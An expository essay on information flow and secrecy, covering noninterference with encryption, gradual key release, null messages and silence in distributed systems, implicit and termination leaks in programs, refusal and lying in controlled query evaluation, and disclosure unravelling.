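The program must also use keys only for encryption and decryption. Suppose it generates a key, keeps it if it begins with 0, and otherwise generates another. The resulting key begins with 0 three times out of four, and the cipher's guarantees don't cover keys chosen this way. The program must not calculate with ciphertexts either, because it could use their random bits as the coin toss in the example with numbers from 1 to 100. Finally, failed decryption attempts must be visible in the simplified model.

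These conditions mostly concern what a program sends out. Lund and Mödersheim point out that the 2008 model also restricts what an attacker may send in, so that an encrypted message can never arrive where the program expects a number. Their definition removes this restriction by varying the cipher. For any run with one secret, there must be another way the cipher could have worked that would give the attacker the same view with a different secret. This resembles Shannon's "might have been" keys, with whole ciphers in place of keys. They checked their proof by computer, but they leave open whether a result like Laud's holds for their model.

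### Releasing the key on purpose

Sometimes the sender wants the secret to come out eventually. A film distributor might send an encrypted film to cinemas in advance and publish the key on the day of release. The distributor only wants to prevent audiences from watching the film early.

Askarov and Sabelfeld handle such cases by tracking what the attacker knows after each event. They use the coarse version of knowledge gain, in which knowledge is the set K(o) of secrets still possible. If a program publishes the sum of two secret numbers and the sum is 10, the set contains (1, 9), (2, 8) and every other pair that adds up to 10. As events accumulate, the set can shrink but never grow. The programmer marks certain events as releases. A program satisfies *gradual release* if

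K(o₁, …, oᵢ) = K(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁) whenever oᵢ is not a release.

In other words, the attacker may learn something only at the marked events. Askarov and Sabelfeld use the following program as an illustration, in which h is the secret and everyone can see l and m:

```
k := newkey
l := encrypt(k, h)
release(k)
m := h
```

If h is the order to stay or to leave, and the actual order is to leave, the attacker's knowledge develops like this:

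| Event | Orders still possible |
|---|---|
| Start | stay, leave |
| The program publishes the ciphertext | stay, leave |
| The program releases the key | leave |
| The program publishes the order itself | leave |

The set shrinks only at the release, so the program passes. The last line reveals nothing new, because by then the attacker can already decrypt l. Without the third line, the set would shrink at the last line, which isn't marked as a release, so the program would fail.

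The second row depends on the rule about initial vectors. Before the release, a ciphertext of "stay" and a ciphertext of "leave" count as counterparts if their vectors match. After the release, ciphertexts count as counterparts only if their keys and plaintexts match as well, so these two no longer do. If the ciphertext also contains a second key, the definition takes into account that the attacker now has that key too.

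For programs that release nothing, gradual release is equivalent to noninterference if the language has no encryption, and to possibilistic noninterference if it does. So a condition on what the attacker knows again matches a condition on what changes when the secret changes. Askarov and Sabelfeld also show that openly declassifying a value is equivalent to encrypting it with a fresh key and releasing the key immediately. In their model, releasing a secret therefore differs from releasing its ciphertext only in whether and when the key is released.

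### Recordings that become readable later

In gradual release, an observer learns the key only when the program releases it, but in practice an employee may leak it, or someone may build a computer that can decrypt the data without it. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, warns that adversaries may be collecting American data now in order to decrypt it once large quantum computers exist. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributes the phrase "harvest now, decrypt later" to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets federal encryption standards. NIST and two other agencies had already issued a joint warning about this in August 2023, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

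The order directs the government's budget office to set deadlines for federal agencies' most sensitive systems to adopt *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It treats national security systems separately. The agencies' systems must use these methods to establish keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order doesn't explain the gap, but starting with keys makes sense because someone who learns to break a method of establishing keys can read traffic recorded years earlier, whereas breaking a signature scheme mainly helps with forgeries from then on.

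Quantum computers also complicate the definitions of computational secrecy. Laud's 2001 definition covers only attackers who use efficient algorithms on ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm that breaks several widely used methods of establishing keys. A program that relies on one of these methods could therefore be secure under Laud's definition but insecure against an attacker with a large quantum computer. Under ordinary noninterference, the program is insecure whether or not the attacker has such a computer.

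Suppose the spy records an encrypted list of the ministry's informants in 2026 and decrypts it in 2035. When was secrecy breached? The causal flow happened in 2026. So did the knowledge gain of an ideal reasoner, if the recording fits only one list. This distinguishes the case from the one-time pad, where even an ideal reasoner had to wait for the key:

One-time pad, one-bit order: I(M; K | C) = 1
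Short key, ciphertext that fits only one plaintext: I(M; K | C) = 0

Here I(M; K | C) is the information the key adds for an ideal reasoner who already has the ciphertext. A quantum computer built in 2035 only lets the spy finish a calculation whose result was already fixed, and is not evidence about the informants.

The best argument for dating the breach to 2026 is that the ministry could do nothing about the recording afterwards. Switching to a better cipher in 2030 would protect the lists it sends from then on, but not the one the spy already has. Officials who wait to switch until they learn of a successful decryption will be too late to protect that list.

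But until 2035 nobody had learned a name. If the spy's archive had burned down in 2034, nobody would have learned one from it. Dating the breach to the recording would also mean that every company that stores backups of its customers' encrypted files has breached their secrecy, even if it never tries to read them. It seems more accurate to say that the list became exposed in 2026 and stopped being secret in 2035. (Whether the spy wronged anyone by recording it is a separate question.)

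The ministry, however, has to choose a cipher before it knows whether or when anyone will decrypt the recording. It needs to compare how long the cipher is likely to hold with how long the message must stay secret. A cipher that is likely to hold for ten years is good enough for an order to leave the embassy tomorrow, but not for the names of informants who may live another forty.

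## How can an observer learn from a message that never comes?

Suppose the ministry stops using codes and instead agrees with the embassy that it will telephone at noon if the order is to leave (S = 1) and won't telephone if the order is to stay (S = 0). When the phone hasn't rung by 12:01, the staff know that the order is to stay. A spy who knows about the arrangement and can hear the phone through the wall knows this too.

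Now suppose the line is dead one day in ten, whatever the order, and the staff can't tell when. Let L = 1 if the line works. The phone rings only if S = 1 and L = 1, so

P(silence | do(S=0)) = 1
P(silence | do(S=1)) = 0.1

If the staff start from even odds, silence raises their probability for "stay" to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Silence no longer rules out the order to leave, although a ring would still make that order certain. On average, the staff gain 0.76 bits. If they could test the line, as the observer of the warning light could check the sensor's power, they would gain an average of 0.9 bits.

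Silence also takes time to become informative. Suppose the line is reliable and the call, if there is one, is equally likely to come at any moment between noon and one. By 12:30 the staff are 67 per cent sure they are staying, by 12:45 they are 80 per cent sure, and at one o'clock they are certain. If there were no limit on how late the call could come, they could never be certain, and without a clock they couldn't tell how long they had waited.

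### Message chains, clocks and null messages

In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1985) studied distributed computing without clocks, in which several computers or programs, called *processes*, work together by exchanging messages. Each process has access only to its own history of messages and internal steps, and there is no limit on how long a message may take to arrive. Chandy and Misra use the coarse version of knowledge, with a process's history as its observation.

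They prove that a process can gain knowledge about the state of the others only by receiving a message. When a process sends a message or takes an internal step, it would have done the same in every course of events consistent with its history, so it can't rule any of them out. When it receives a message, it can rule out those in which nobody sent that message. To learn of a more distant event, a process needs an unbroken chain of messages from the event to itself. It follows that no process can detect that another has crashed, because a crashed process sends nothing and a slow one may have sent nothing yet.

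In such systems, learning about a distant event requires transmission. But Chandy and Misra point out that most of their results don't carry over to a model that includes time, so this requirement doesn't show that information flow is transmission in general.

If processes share a clock and every message arrives within a known period, a process that has received nothing by the deadline can infer that no process sent it a message. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) credits this idea to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who described it as "sending a message by not sending a message" and called the unsent message a *null message*.

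In *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, Ben-Zvi and Moses show how silences combine with messages. If a message from i to j takes at most b units of time, j can tell by time t + b if i sent nothing at time t. There is therefore a link from i at time t to j at time t + b even if i sends nothing. A chain can consist of messages, these links and periods of waiting in one place. They prove that an agent can know of an unpredictable event elsewhere only if such a chain leads from the event to the agent.

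For instance, the ministry could phone a consulate at noon only if the order is to leave, and the consulate could send a car to the embassy if it has heard nothing by 12:01. If the order is to stay, silence replaces the ministry's message to the consulate. The consulate could instead phone the embassy at 12:05 only if the ministry has phoned the consulate. Then, if the order is to stay, silence replaces both messages, and the embassy knows the order by 12:06 although nobody has sent anything.

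The theorem covers only unpredictable events because agents can know about predictable ones without any chain. In an example from Ben-Zvi and Moses, Alice knows at ten o'clock that Bob is in bed because he always goes to bed by 9:30. (The detective who reads the bridge log doesn't need a chain from the islander either.)

People can even learn from silence what others know. Without clocks, Charlie can know that Bob knows about something that happened to Alice only if a chain of messages runs from Alice through Bob to Charlie. If they have clocks, Bob and Charlie don't need to communicate. If they both know that Alice will stop writing to both of them when the event occurs, once the deadline for her next letters passes and none have arrived, each knows that the other also knows about the event.

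Not every absent message is informative. If the ministry never phones at noon, whatever the order is, the embassy learns nothing when no call comes at noon today. Nataf and colleagues therefore count an absent message as a null message only if the sender would have sent a real one at that time in some other possible run of the system.

### When the sender may have crashed

Silence is ambiguous if the phone line might be dead. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) analyses this problem with a fixed limit on failures instead of a probability. At most f processes crash in any run, and a crashed process sends nothing more. If f = 0, an observer who hears nothing can infer that the condition for silence holds. If f is at least 1, silence from one process shows only that the condition holds or that the process has crashed. This is sometimes enough. For example, the machines that maintain a shared database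 may abandon an update if any of them objects or crashes, so they don't need to know which happened.

If at most f processes can crash, an observer can be certain that a condition holds when f + 1 processes stay silent, provided each would have sent a message had the condition been false. At least one of them must have been working, and it would have sent a message if the condition were false. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) notes that the same idea works even when faulty processes can behave arbitrarily. But if each process has its own condition for silence, an earlier version of *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) proves that the observer learns only that at least one of the conditions holds. Suppose two guards at separate doors will each ring if they see an intruder, and at most one of them is asleep. If neither rings, their employer knows that at least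 one of the doors is clear, but not which.

Goren and Moses also prove a result in the other direction, the *Silent Choir Theorem*. Suppose process j starts with a value v that is 0 or 1, and process i is to learn it. Time advances in rounds, and a message takes one round. Let F be the set of processes that crash during the run, and let R(t) be the set of processes that a chain of real messages from j has reached by time t, including j itself. If i knows at time m that v = 1, and there is no chain of real messages from j to i, then m > 0 and

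| F ∪ R(m−1) | > f.

In a run without crashes, at least f + 1 processes, called the silent choir, must have the information one round before i does. If there were only f of them, they could all have crashed before passing anything on, and i would have had the same history with v = 0.

In this case, adapted from Nataf and colleagues, at most one office can fail (f = 1). At noon the ministry tells the consulate whether the order is to stay or to leave. At one o'clock the consulate phones the embassy unless the ministry has told it "stay". The ministry also phones the embassy at noon, but only if the order is to leave. An office that fails makes no calls.

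| Order | Failure | Ministry phones embassy at noon | Consulate phones embassy at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | none | no | no |
| Stay | consulate | no | no |
| Stay | ministry | no | yes |
| Leave | none | yes | yes |
| Leave | consulate | yes | no |
| Leave | ministry | no | yes |

If the embassy hears nothing at either time, it can conclude that the order is to stay. If the ministry never phones the embassy directly, the embassy has only the information in the last column. Silence could then mean either that the order is to stay or that the order is to leave and the consulate has failed.

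When the order is to stay and nothing fails, the only call under either arrangement is from the ministry to the consulate. A complete recording of the telephone traffic would be the same under both arrangements, but the embassy learns the order under only one of them.

Both arrangements also satisfy the condition in the Silent Choir Theorem, because by one o'clock two offices know the order and f + 1 = 2. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Nataf and colleagues replace it with a stricter one. For every set B of processes that, together with those that really crashed, has at most f members, there must be a route from the source to the observer that doesn't rely on a null message from any member of B. If B contains only the consulate, the ministry's silence towards the embassy provides such a route. If B contains only the ministry, the route is the ministry's real call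 to the consulate followed by the consulate's silence. Without the direct call, every route relies on the consulate's silence.

The certainty comes from the assumption that at most one office fails. If each office instead fails independently with probability 0.1, the embassy can't be certain. If it starts from even odds, it can be about 90 per cent sure that the order is to stay after silence from the consulate alone, and about 99 per cent sure after silence from both offices.

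Engineers use null messages because they are cheap in ordinary runs, although unusual runs require more messages. Nataf and colleagues describe a network in which a chain of real messages costs $1,001. With null messages, the same information costs $2 when the source has its usual value and nothing fails, and at most $3,003 otherwise. If 2 runs in 102 are unusual, null messages cost at most $6,206 in total, compared with $102,102 for real messages.

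### Assignments that a program skips

Programs can leak secrets in the same way. Let h be a secret bit and y a variable that anyone can read:

```
y := 0
if h = 1 then y := 1
```

If h is 0, the program skips the second assignment and y remains 0, so a reader learns the secret from something the program didn't do. This is an *implicit flow*, whereas `y := h` is an explicit flow.

Some security tools attach a label to secret data and carry it along whenever the program copies the data or calculates with it. They find nothing wrong here, because the program only ever puts the constants 0 and 1 into y. An obvious improvement is to label anything that the program assigns inside a branch that depends on labelled data. This catches the run in which h is 1, but when h is 0 there is no assignment to label. The following program gets the whole secret past the improved tool:

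```
x := 0
y := 0
if h = 1 then x := 1
if x = 0 then y := 1
```

If h is 1, the tool labels x, but the program then skips the assignment to y, so y stays 0 and unlabeled. If h is 0, the program skips the assignment to x, so x has no label. The program then sets y to 1 in a branch that seems to depend only on public data. y therefore reveals h in both runs without ever having a label.

The tool fails because it follows a single run, and the leak is a difference between two runs. Analyzing the program's text before it runs can cover both branches. This approach dates to work by Dorothy and Peter Denning in the 1970s, and its main rule forbids assignments to public variables inside branches that depend on secrets. Alternatively, the tool could halt the program just before such an assignment. But the program would then halt only if h is 1, and anyone waiting for its output could notice.

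### Programs that never finish

Analyses in the Dennings' tradition usually permit leaks of this last kind, in which a secret determines whether a program finishes. The traditional definition compares only runs that do finish, and researchers often said that a program could leak at most one bit by failing to. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this is wrong for programs that produce output along the way. Their main example works like this:

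```
for i = 0 to max
    output i
    if i = secret then loop forever
```

If a program counts up from 0, printing each number, and goes silent after printing the secret, an observer who sees 0, 1, 2, 3 and then nothing more can conclude that the secret is 3. Three established tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept programs of this sort. In an experiment, this technique leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds.

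Askarov and colleagues then worked out what these tools do guarantee. As before, let K(o₁, …, oₙ) be the set of secrets that are still possible after n outputs. A program satisfies their version of *termination-insensitive noninterference* if, for every output oₙ that can occur,

K(o₁, …, oₙ) = the union of K(o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, o) over all outputs o that could come next.

The right-hand side is what an observer would know after hearing only that the program had produced another output. The observer may therefore learn from the fact that the program has continued, but not from what it printed. So for a program without randomness, the public inputs fix a single sequence of outputs, and the secret affects only how far the program gets through that sequence.

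An observer who waits for at most t outputs can then distinguish at most t + 1 cases, because the sequence can stop at t different points or reach the end. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so a program that always reveals it exactly needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs. If all values are equally likely, the observer's chance of guessing the secret is at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ, compared with 1/2ᴺ for a blind guess. The counting program therefore leaks about as much as a program of this kind can. At the speed of the experiment, leaking a credit card number would take about eighteen and a half days, and leaking a 128-bit key would take too long to be practical.

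These results are reassuring for long random keys but not for the ministry's order, which is only one bit long. The bound on guessing also depends on all values being equally likely. If the secret is a password, a program can try the most popular passwords first.

Nobody can observe that a program will run forever. Askarov and colleagues nevertheless assume an attacker who can, because they think it unnatural that an attacker would wait indefinitely without noticing that a program is stuck. In their experiment, a second program checked at intervals whether the first program's latest number had changed, and took the first program to be stuck if it hadn't. The interval served as the kind of deadline that null messages require, so a program that was merely slow could have been mistaken for a stuck one.

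Banning all leaks of this kind would rule out many harmless programs. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, give the example of a news widget that contacts a server on every tenth use. The count of uses is secret, and the server might never reply. But tolerating all such leaks would let hostile code run the counting program. Bay and Askarov therefore treat them as a form of declassification, which the programmer must explicitly permit.

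Their definition uses *progress knowledge*, which is what an attacker would know from the events so far and the fact that one more event had occurred. By default, neither the content of the next event nor its occurrence may reveal anything. The programmer can exempt a block of code by supplying a permission for secrets up to some level. Two conditions then apply when the program reaches the end of the block:

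- Reaching the end must reveal no more than that another event has occurred.
- That fact must reveal no more than someone with access to all secrets up to the permitted level already knew.

Suppose a top-secret value determines whether a loop runs forever. The program fails the test if its permission covers only confidential data, but passes if it covers top-secret data. The conditions limit which secrets can leak through progress, but not how much of a permitted secret can leak. Bay and Askarov also present a stricter definition that includes a clock, because a program can reveal a secret by being late as well as by getting stuck.

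### Why silence is still a causal flow

The embassy's staff learned the order even though nothing came down the line at noon. If someone had changed the order to "leave" shortly before noon and left the line alone, the phone would have rung. The noon arrangement therefore involves both causal flow and knowledge gain, like the open note. It is a counterexample to the view that information flows only when someone transmits something, but it fits the definition of flow in terms of interventions.

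Nataf and colleagues use the same comparison to prove that an observer needs a chain of real or null messages to learn the source's value. They take a run in which the value is 1 and change the value to 0, keeping all the crashes the same. If no chain leads from the source to the observer, the observer's history is the same in both runs, so the observer can't know the value. In the terms used here, the crashes are the other inputs L, and without a chain there is no causal flow at that setting of L. Learning the source's value in their model therefore requires causal flow, though not a real message.

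The noninterference test also compares two runs, so it catches the skipped assignment that the labelling tools miss. It catches the endless loop as well, provided that the absence of output counts as part of what the observer sees. (It is harder to say what a person gives away by refusing to answer a question, because there may be no agreed rule for when the person stays silent.)

Whether there is a causal flow depends on whether we ask about the arrangement or a particular day. Suppose the order is to stay and the phone line happens to be dead. The phone would be silent whatever the order, so the order makes no difference to what the staff hear that day. They still become 91 per cent sure that they are staying, because they don't know the line is dead and it works nine days in ten. The arrangement still counts as a causal flow because the order affects what they hear on days when the line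 works.

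## What does a refusal to answer give away?

The observer perceives a refusal, and what it reveals depends on when else the other party would have refused. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* gives the example of a database with medical information about job applicants. The administrator wants to hide from the employer that an applicant has cancer, but doesn't mind confirming that an applicant is free of it.

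The obvious rule is to answer "no" when that is true and to refuse otherwise. But an employer who knows the rule can then read every refusal as a "yes". To prevent this, the database must also refuse when the true answer is "no":

| Rule | Applicant without cancer | Applicant with cancer | What a refusal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if the answer is "yes" | "no" | refusal | the applicant has cancer |
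| Refuse either way | refusal | refusal | nothing |

An applicant with cancer gets the same refusal under both rules, which differ only in how they treat healthy applicants. Nobody can therefore tell what a refusal gives away by examining it alone. If the database refuses whether or not the applicant has cancer, no information about the diagnosis flows causally to the employer, and the employer learns nothing. The disadvantage is that healthy applicants are also refused, even though the administrator would have been willing to confirm their good health.

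American government agencies sometimes answer a request for records by saying they can "neither confirm nor deny" that the records exist. This reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. If the agency usually admits to having no records and gives this reply only in sensitive cases, the reply effectively confirms that the records exist.

### Deciding whether to refuse without looking at the answer

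The problem is harder to spot when no single answer is sensitive by itself. Suppose a company's database reports the highest salary in any group of employees but must not reveal what any one person earns. A journalist asks for the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cara, and the answer is $90,000. She then asks for the highest among Ann and Bob. If that is also $90,000, she can't tell which of them earns it. If it is lower, Cara must earn $90,000, so the database should refuse to answer. But if it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals Cara's salary. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* observes that denials can disclose data in this way.

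The slides *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a remedy for systems that track the observer's probabilities. Before answering, the system checks what the answer would reveal for every possible value of the secret, not just the actual one. In the salary example, it would refuse the second question even if Ann earned $90,000, because the answer would have exposed Cara under other salaries that fit the first answer. The decision to refuse then depends only on what the journalist already knows, so she can't learn anything new from the refusal.

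### Controlled query evaluation

Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied this kind of protection in *Answering queries without revealing secrets* (1983), and Joachim Biskup and others developed it into *controlled query evaluation*. The administrator lists the statements to protect, called potential secrets. The system keeps a log of the user's assumed initial knowledge and the answers given so far. Before each answer, a component called the censor checks whether the log and the new answer together would imply a potential secret. If so, the system refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

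Confidentiality here means that the user can never be certain that a potential secret is true. For each potential secret, there must be a possible database that makes it false, fits what the user knew at the start, and would have produced the same answers.

Biskup and Tadros, in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, work through a case with two potential secrets. In medical terms, suppose the administrator wants to hide both cancer and HIV, and the employer first asks whether the applicant has at least one of them, and then whether the applicant has cancer:

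| Applicant has | "Cancer or HIV?" | "Cancer?" |
|---|---|---|
| both | yes | refusal |
| only cancer | yes | refusal |
| only HIV | yes | refusal |
| neither | no | no |

The system answers the first question because "yes" doesn't establish either disease. If the applicant has only HIV, an honest "no" to the second question would reveal the HIV, so the system refuses. That refusal also protects applicants with cancer, because if the system answered "no" for people with only HIV, a refusal would reveal that the applicant has cancer.

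The refusals in this example reveal nothing beyond the first answer. That answer, "yes", raises the employer's probability of cancer from 10 to 53 per cent if each disease affects one applicant in ten independently. The definition permits this because it uses the coarse version of knowledge gain, in which only certainty counts. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020) describes a stricter requirement, under which some database with no policy violations must give the same answers. No such database would answer "yes" to the first question here. Biskup and Tadros defend the weaker requirement on practical grounds, noting that noninterference may be too restrictive for databases because it prevents the user from learning that some secret holds, even if the user can't tell which one.

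### When the database doesn't know

Many databases are incomplete, so "I don't know" is a third possible answer. Biskup and Weibert show that giving this answer can also be unsafe. If the system refuses only when it has a definite answer, the user can infer from a refusal that the answer is "yes" or "no", and earlier answers may already have excluded one of them.

Their censor therefore sometimes refuses when the database has no answer. If only "yes" would reveal a secret, it refuses for both "yes" and "I don't know", and still truthfully answers "no". It can confirm that healthy applicants are healthy after all, because a refusal could mean either that an applicant is ill or that the record is missing. Biskup and Weibert prove that no censor of this type can make fewer extra refusals.

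The protection this provides depends on how many records are missing. Suppose the database lists 10 per cent of applicants as having cancer and 89 per cent as free of it, and has no information on the remaining 1 per cent. A refusal then means cancer in 10 cases out of 11, so the employer can be 91 per cent sure that the applicant has cancer, even though the system meets the definition of confidentiality.

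### Lying instead of refusing

Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proposed in 1995 that a system could give false answers instead of refusing. But a truthful answer can leave such a system with no safe answer to a later question. Suppose an employer asks whether an applicant has at least one of cancer and HIV. The applicant has both, and the system truthfully says "yes". If the employer then asks about cancer, "yes" reveals cancer and "no" implies HIV. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, avoid this problem by also protecting the statement that at least one potential secret is true. Their system would answer "no" to the employer's first question.

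It would also answer "no" for an applicant with neither disease. If every applicant gets a "no", an employer who knows the rule learns as little from it as from a refusal given to every applicant. An employer who doesn't know the rule will believe the "no", whereas a refusal would have shown that the system was withholding something. But Biskup and Weibert point out that a system that only refuses never gives a false answer, which matters to doctors and nurses who use it to choose medication.

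Refusing to *do* something can be just as revealing. Suppose an employee tries to book a meeting room that the directors have secretly reserved. If the system rejects the booking, she learns that someone else has the room. Under the method of Biskup and colleagues, the system explains the conflict if this gives no secret away. Otherwise it reports that the booking succeeded and leaves the database as it was. (The lie works until she tries the door.)

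### What the protections assume about the observer

Both methods depend on the log being right about what the user already knows. Suppose the employer asks whether an applicant takes a certain drug, and the system says yes because nothing in the log connects the drug with cancer. If the employer knows that doctors prescribe it only for cancer, the answer reveals the diagnosis. Lying is also risky because an employer with independent evidence of the diagnosis can detect the lie.

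A person with a secret has to guess what others know. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner, in *Agent-based Epistemic Secrecy*, take the case of Alfred, who is having an affair with his colleague Carla. He doesn't want his wife even to suspect the affair, but he only needs to keep Carla from being sure that he has children. By their definition, Alfred preserves secrecy if nothing he does gives a secret away, judging by what he thinks the two women believe. The definition is realistic about how people guard secrets, but Alfred could satisfy it even if his wife already knew everything.

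How much a refusal gives away also depends on whether the user knows which statements are secret. A user who doesn't know can't easily tell what a refusal is protecting, so the system can refuse less often. In *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) compared refusing with lying when the user doesn't know the policy and the system must hide whether a statement is true or false. He found that refusing can preserve the same secrets while giving more useful answers.

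How much a refusal reveals also depends on whether the user knows how the censor works. Bonatti, in *A False Sense of Security (Extended Abstract)*, criticises several later systems that check only whether a secret follows logically from the visible answers. Someone who knows such a system's algorithm can often work backwards from what it shows to what it hides. These methods therefore assume that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. Their designers did not state this assumption, and Bonatti considers it typically false in practice. The refusal that meant "yes" has the same defect, because anyone who knows the rule can infer the secret even though the refusal never states it.

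### Why only the worst seller stays silent

People who refuse to answer seldom state their rule for refusing, so observers have to infer it from those people's interests. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed the *unravelling argument*, which concerns what happens when people can prove good news about themselves and observers know they can.

Suppose sellers offer products of quality 1 to 10, with each quality equally common. Every seller knows the quality of their own product and can prove it to buyers at no cost, but can't fake the proof. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses anything, every product sells for the average, 5.5. Sellers with qualities 6 to 10 can then get more by disclosing, which lowers the average quality of the products whose sellers stay silent:

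| Qualities still silent | Average | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Buyers and sellers who can work this out in advance don't need to go through the steps. Whenever sellers of different qualities stay silent, the best of them is above the group's average and would gain by disclosing. So only the seller with quality 1 has no reason to speak, and buyers can infer from silence that the quality is 1.

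The argument fails if proof is expensive. If disclosing costs 2, for example, the process stops with sellers of qualities 1 to 5 still silent. A seller with quality 5 would have 3 left after paying for the proof, which is what buyers pay when a seller stays silent. Silence is also ambiguous if some sellers have no way to prove their quality, much as it was when the embassy's phone line might have been dead.

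### How people interpret silence in the laboratory

The argument also assumes that buyers are suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where senders could disclose or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they were told. Participants earned cash that depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The experimenters also asked participants about their beliefs, to compare their actions with their expectations.

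Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The amount they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

In the market above, suppose buyers pay 4 for a product whose seller stays silent. Sellers who correctly predict this have a reason to stay silent if their quality is 1, 2 or 3, and to disclose if it is 5 or more. The seller with quality 4 gets the same price either way. If that seller also discloses, the silent products have an average quality of 2, so buyers pay twice what those products are worth on average. But buyers who learn the true quality after each purchase can notice that they are overpaying and offer less, and unravelling can resume.

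The credulous buyer and the sceptical one observe the same silence, and quality affects that silence in the same way. They differ in how well they know the seller's rule for when to stay silent. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

### How other people's disclosures change what silence means

Return to the job applicants, and suppose that they can now give the employer a medical certificate showing that they don't have cancer. One applicant in ten has cancer and can't get a certificate. If a share d of the healthy applicants hand one in, the employer's probability that a silent applicant has cancer is

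P(cancer | silent) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − d)).

| Healthy applicants who hand in a certificate | Probability that a silent applicant has cancer |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| half | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |
| all | 100% |

An applicant with cancer says nothing in every row, but her silence goes from uninformative to conclusive as more healthy applicants come forward. Their certificates contain no information about her, and her diagnosis has no effect on them. The employer can infer her diagnosis from her silence because the certificates show that healthy applicants come forward.

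What the employer learns also depends on her own rule. Suppose she never discusses her health with employers and would have kept quiet even if she were well. If the employer knows this, it learns nothing from her silence, however many others hand in certificates. But if it can't distinguish her from the other applicants, its probability that she is ill still rises to 53 per cent when 90 per cent of the healthy ones hand in certificates. Her diagnosis made no difference to what the employer saw, although there is still causal flow in the arrangement as a whole, as with the dead phone line.

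She can't easily correct the inference by explaining her principle, since applicants who are hiding cancer could give the same explanation. In the database, the administrator protected people with cancer by refusing to answer for healthy applicants as well. With certificates, healthy applicants decide for themselves whether to disclose their health, and each gains by doing so. To restore the protection, someone would have to stop employers from accepting certificates.

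## How can an observer learn a secret that had no effect on what it saw?

Someone seals a red card in one envelope and a blue card in another, shuffles the envelopes, and hands one to Ann and one to Bob. Ann opens hers, finds the red card, and knows that Bob has the blue one. But if someone had secretly swapped Bob's card for a different one after the shuffle, Ann would have seen the same thing.

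Here the secret is the colour of Bob's card after the shuffle, and the observation is the colour of Ann's:

P(Ann sees red | Bob has blue) = 1
P(Ann sees red | Bob has red) = 0
P(Ann sees red | do(Bob has blue)) = P(Ann sees red | do(Bob has red)) = 1/2

If a secret has no effect on an observation, the observation depends only on the other inputs, so O = f(L). Setting S from outside leaves the distribution of L alone, and P(O=o | do(S=s)) is then just P(O=o). But

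P(O=o | S=s) = the sum of P(L=ℓ | S=s) over all settings ℓ with f(ℓ) = o,

which can differ from P(O=o) if S and L are correlated. An observer can therefore learn such a secret only through a correlation between the secret and the other inputs. This correlation can arise in several ways.

### Common causes, predictions, selection and constraints

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives figures for a case that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described. The leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe usually eat together. The food is tainted one night in ten. Each of them falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. The diagram is

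leading man's illness ← tainted food → leading lady's illness.

The leading lady and the leading man are each ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent. Suppose the troupe wants to hide the leading lady's illness, and a critic hears only that the leading man is ill. The critic's probability that the leading lady is ill rises from 17 to 43 per cent. But if someone made the leading lady ill on random nights, the leading man would still be ill on only 17 per cent of them.

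An observer can also learn about a cause of the secret and predict the secret from it. In an example from Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, a man tells a friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday:

Sunday's announcement ← intention → Monday's trip.

This is another common cause, but here the friend learns of the cause itself, and does so before the secret event happens. Suppose the man intends to go on half of all Mondays, announces his plans truthfully, and does the opposite one time in ten. He has then announced 90 per cent of the trips he makes. If someone instead forced him downtown on random Mondays, he would have announced only half of those trips. (In McLean's example of the two users, the observation itself was a cause of the secret.)

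Selection works differently. Suppose a club admits anyone who is rich or famous, and one applicant in ten is rich and one in ten is famous, independently of each other:

wealth → membership ← fame.

Fame and wealth are independent among applicants but not among members, because a member who isn't famous must be rich. Membership is a *collider*, meaning a variable that two others both affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains that two independent variables can become dependent for someone who knows the value of their collider. The key in the embassy's rubbish was informative for the same reason, with the transmission as the collider.

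If a member secretly loses his fortune after joining, he doesn't become any more famous, so his wealth has no effect on whether a visitor recognises him. But his wealth may have affected whether the club admitted him. If the visitor finds out that he is a member by meeting him at the club, his membership is part of the observation, and there is causal flow from his wealth to what the visitor observes. Selection therefore gives knowledge without causal flow only if we take his membership as given.

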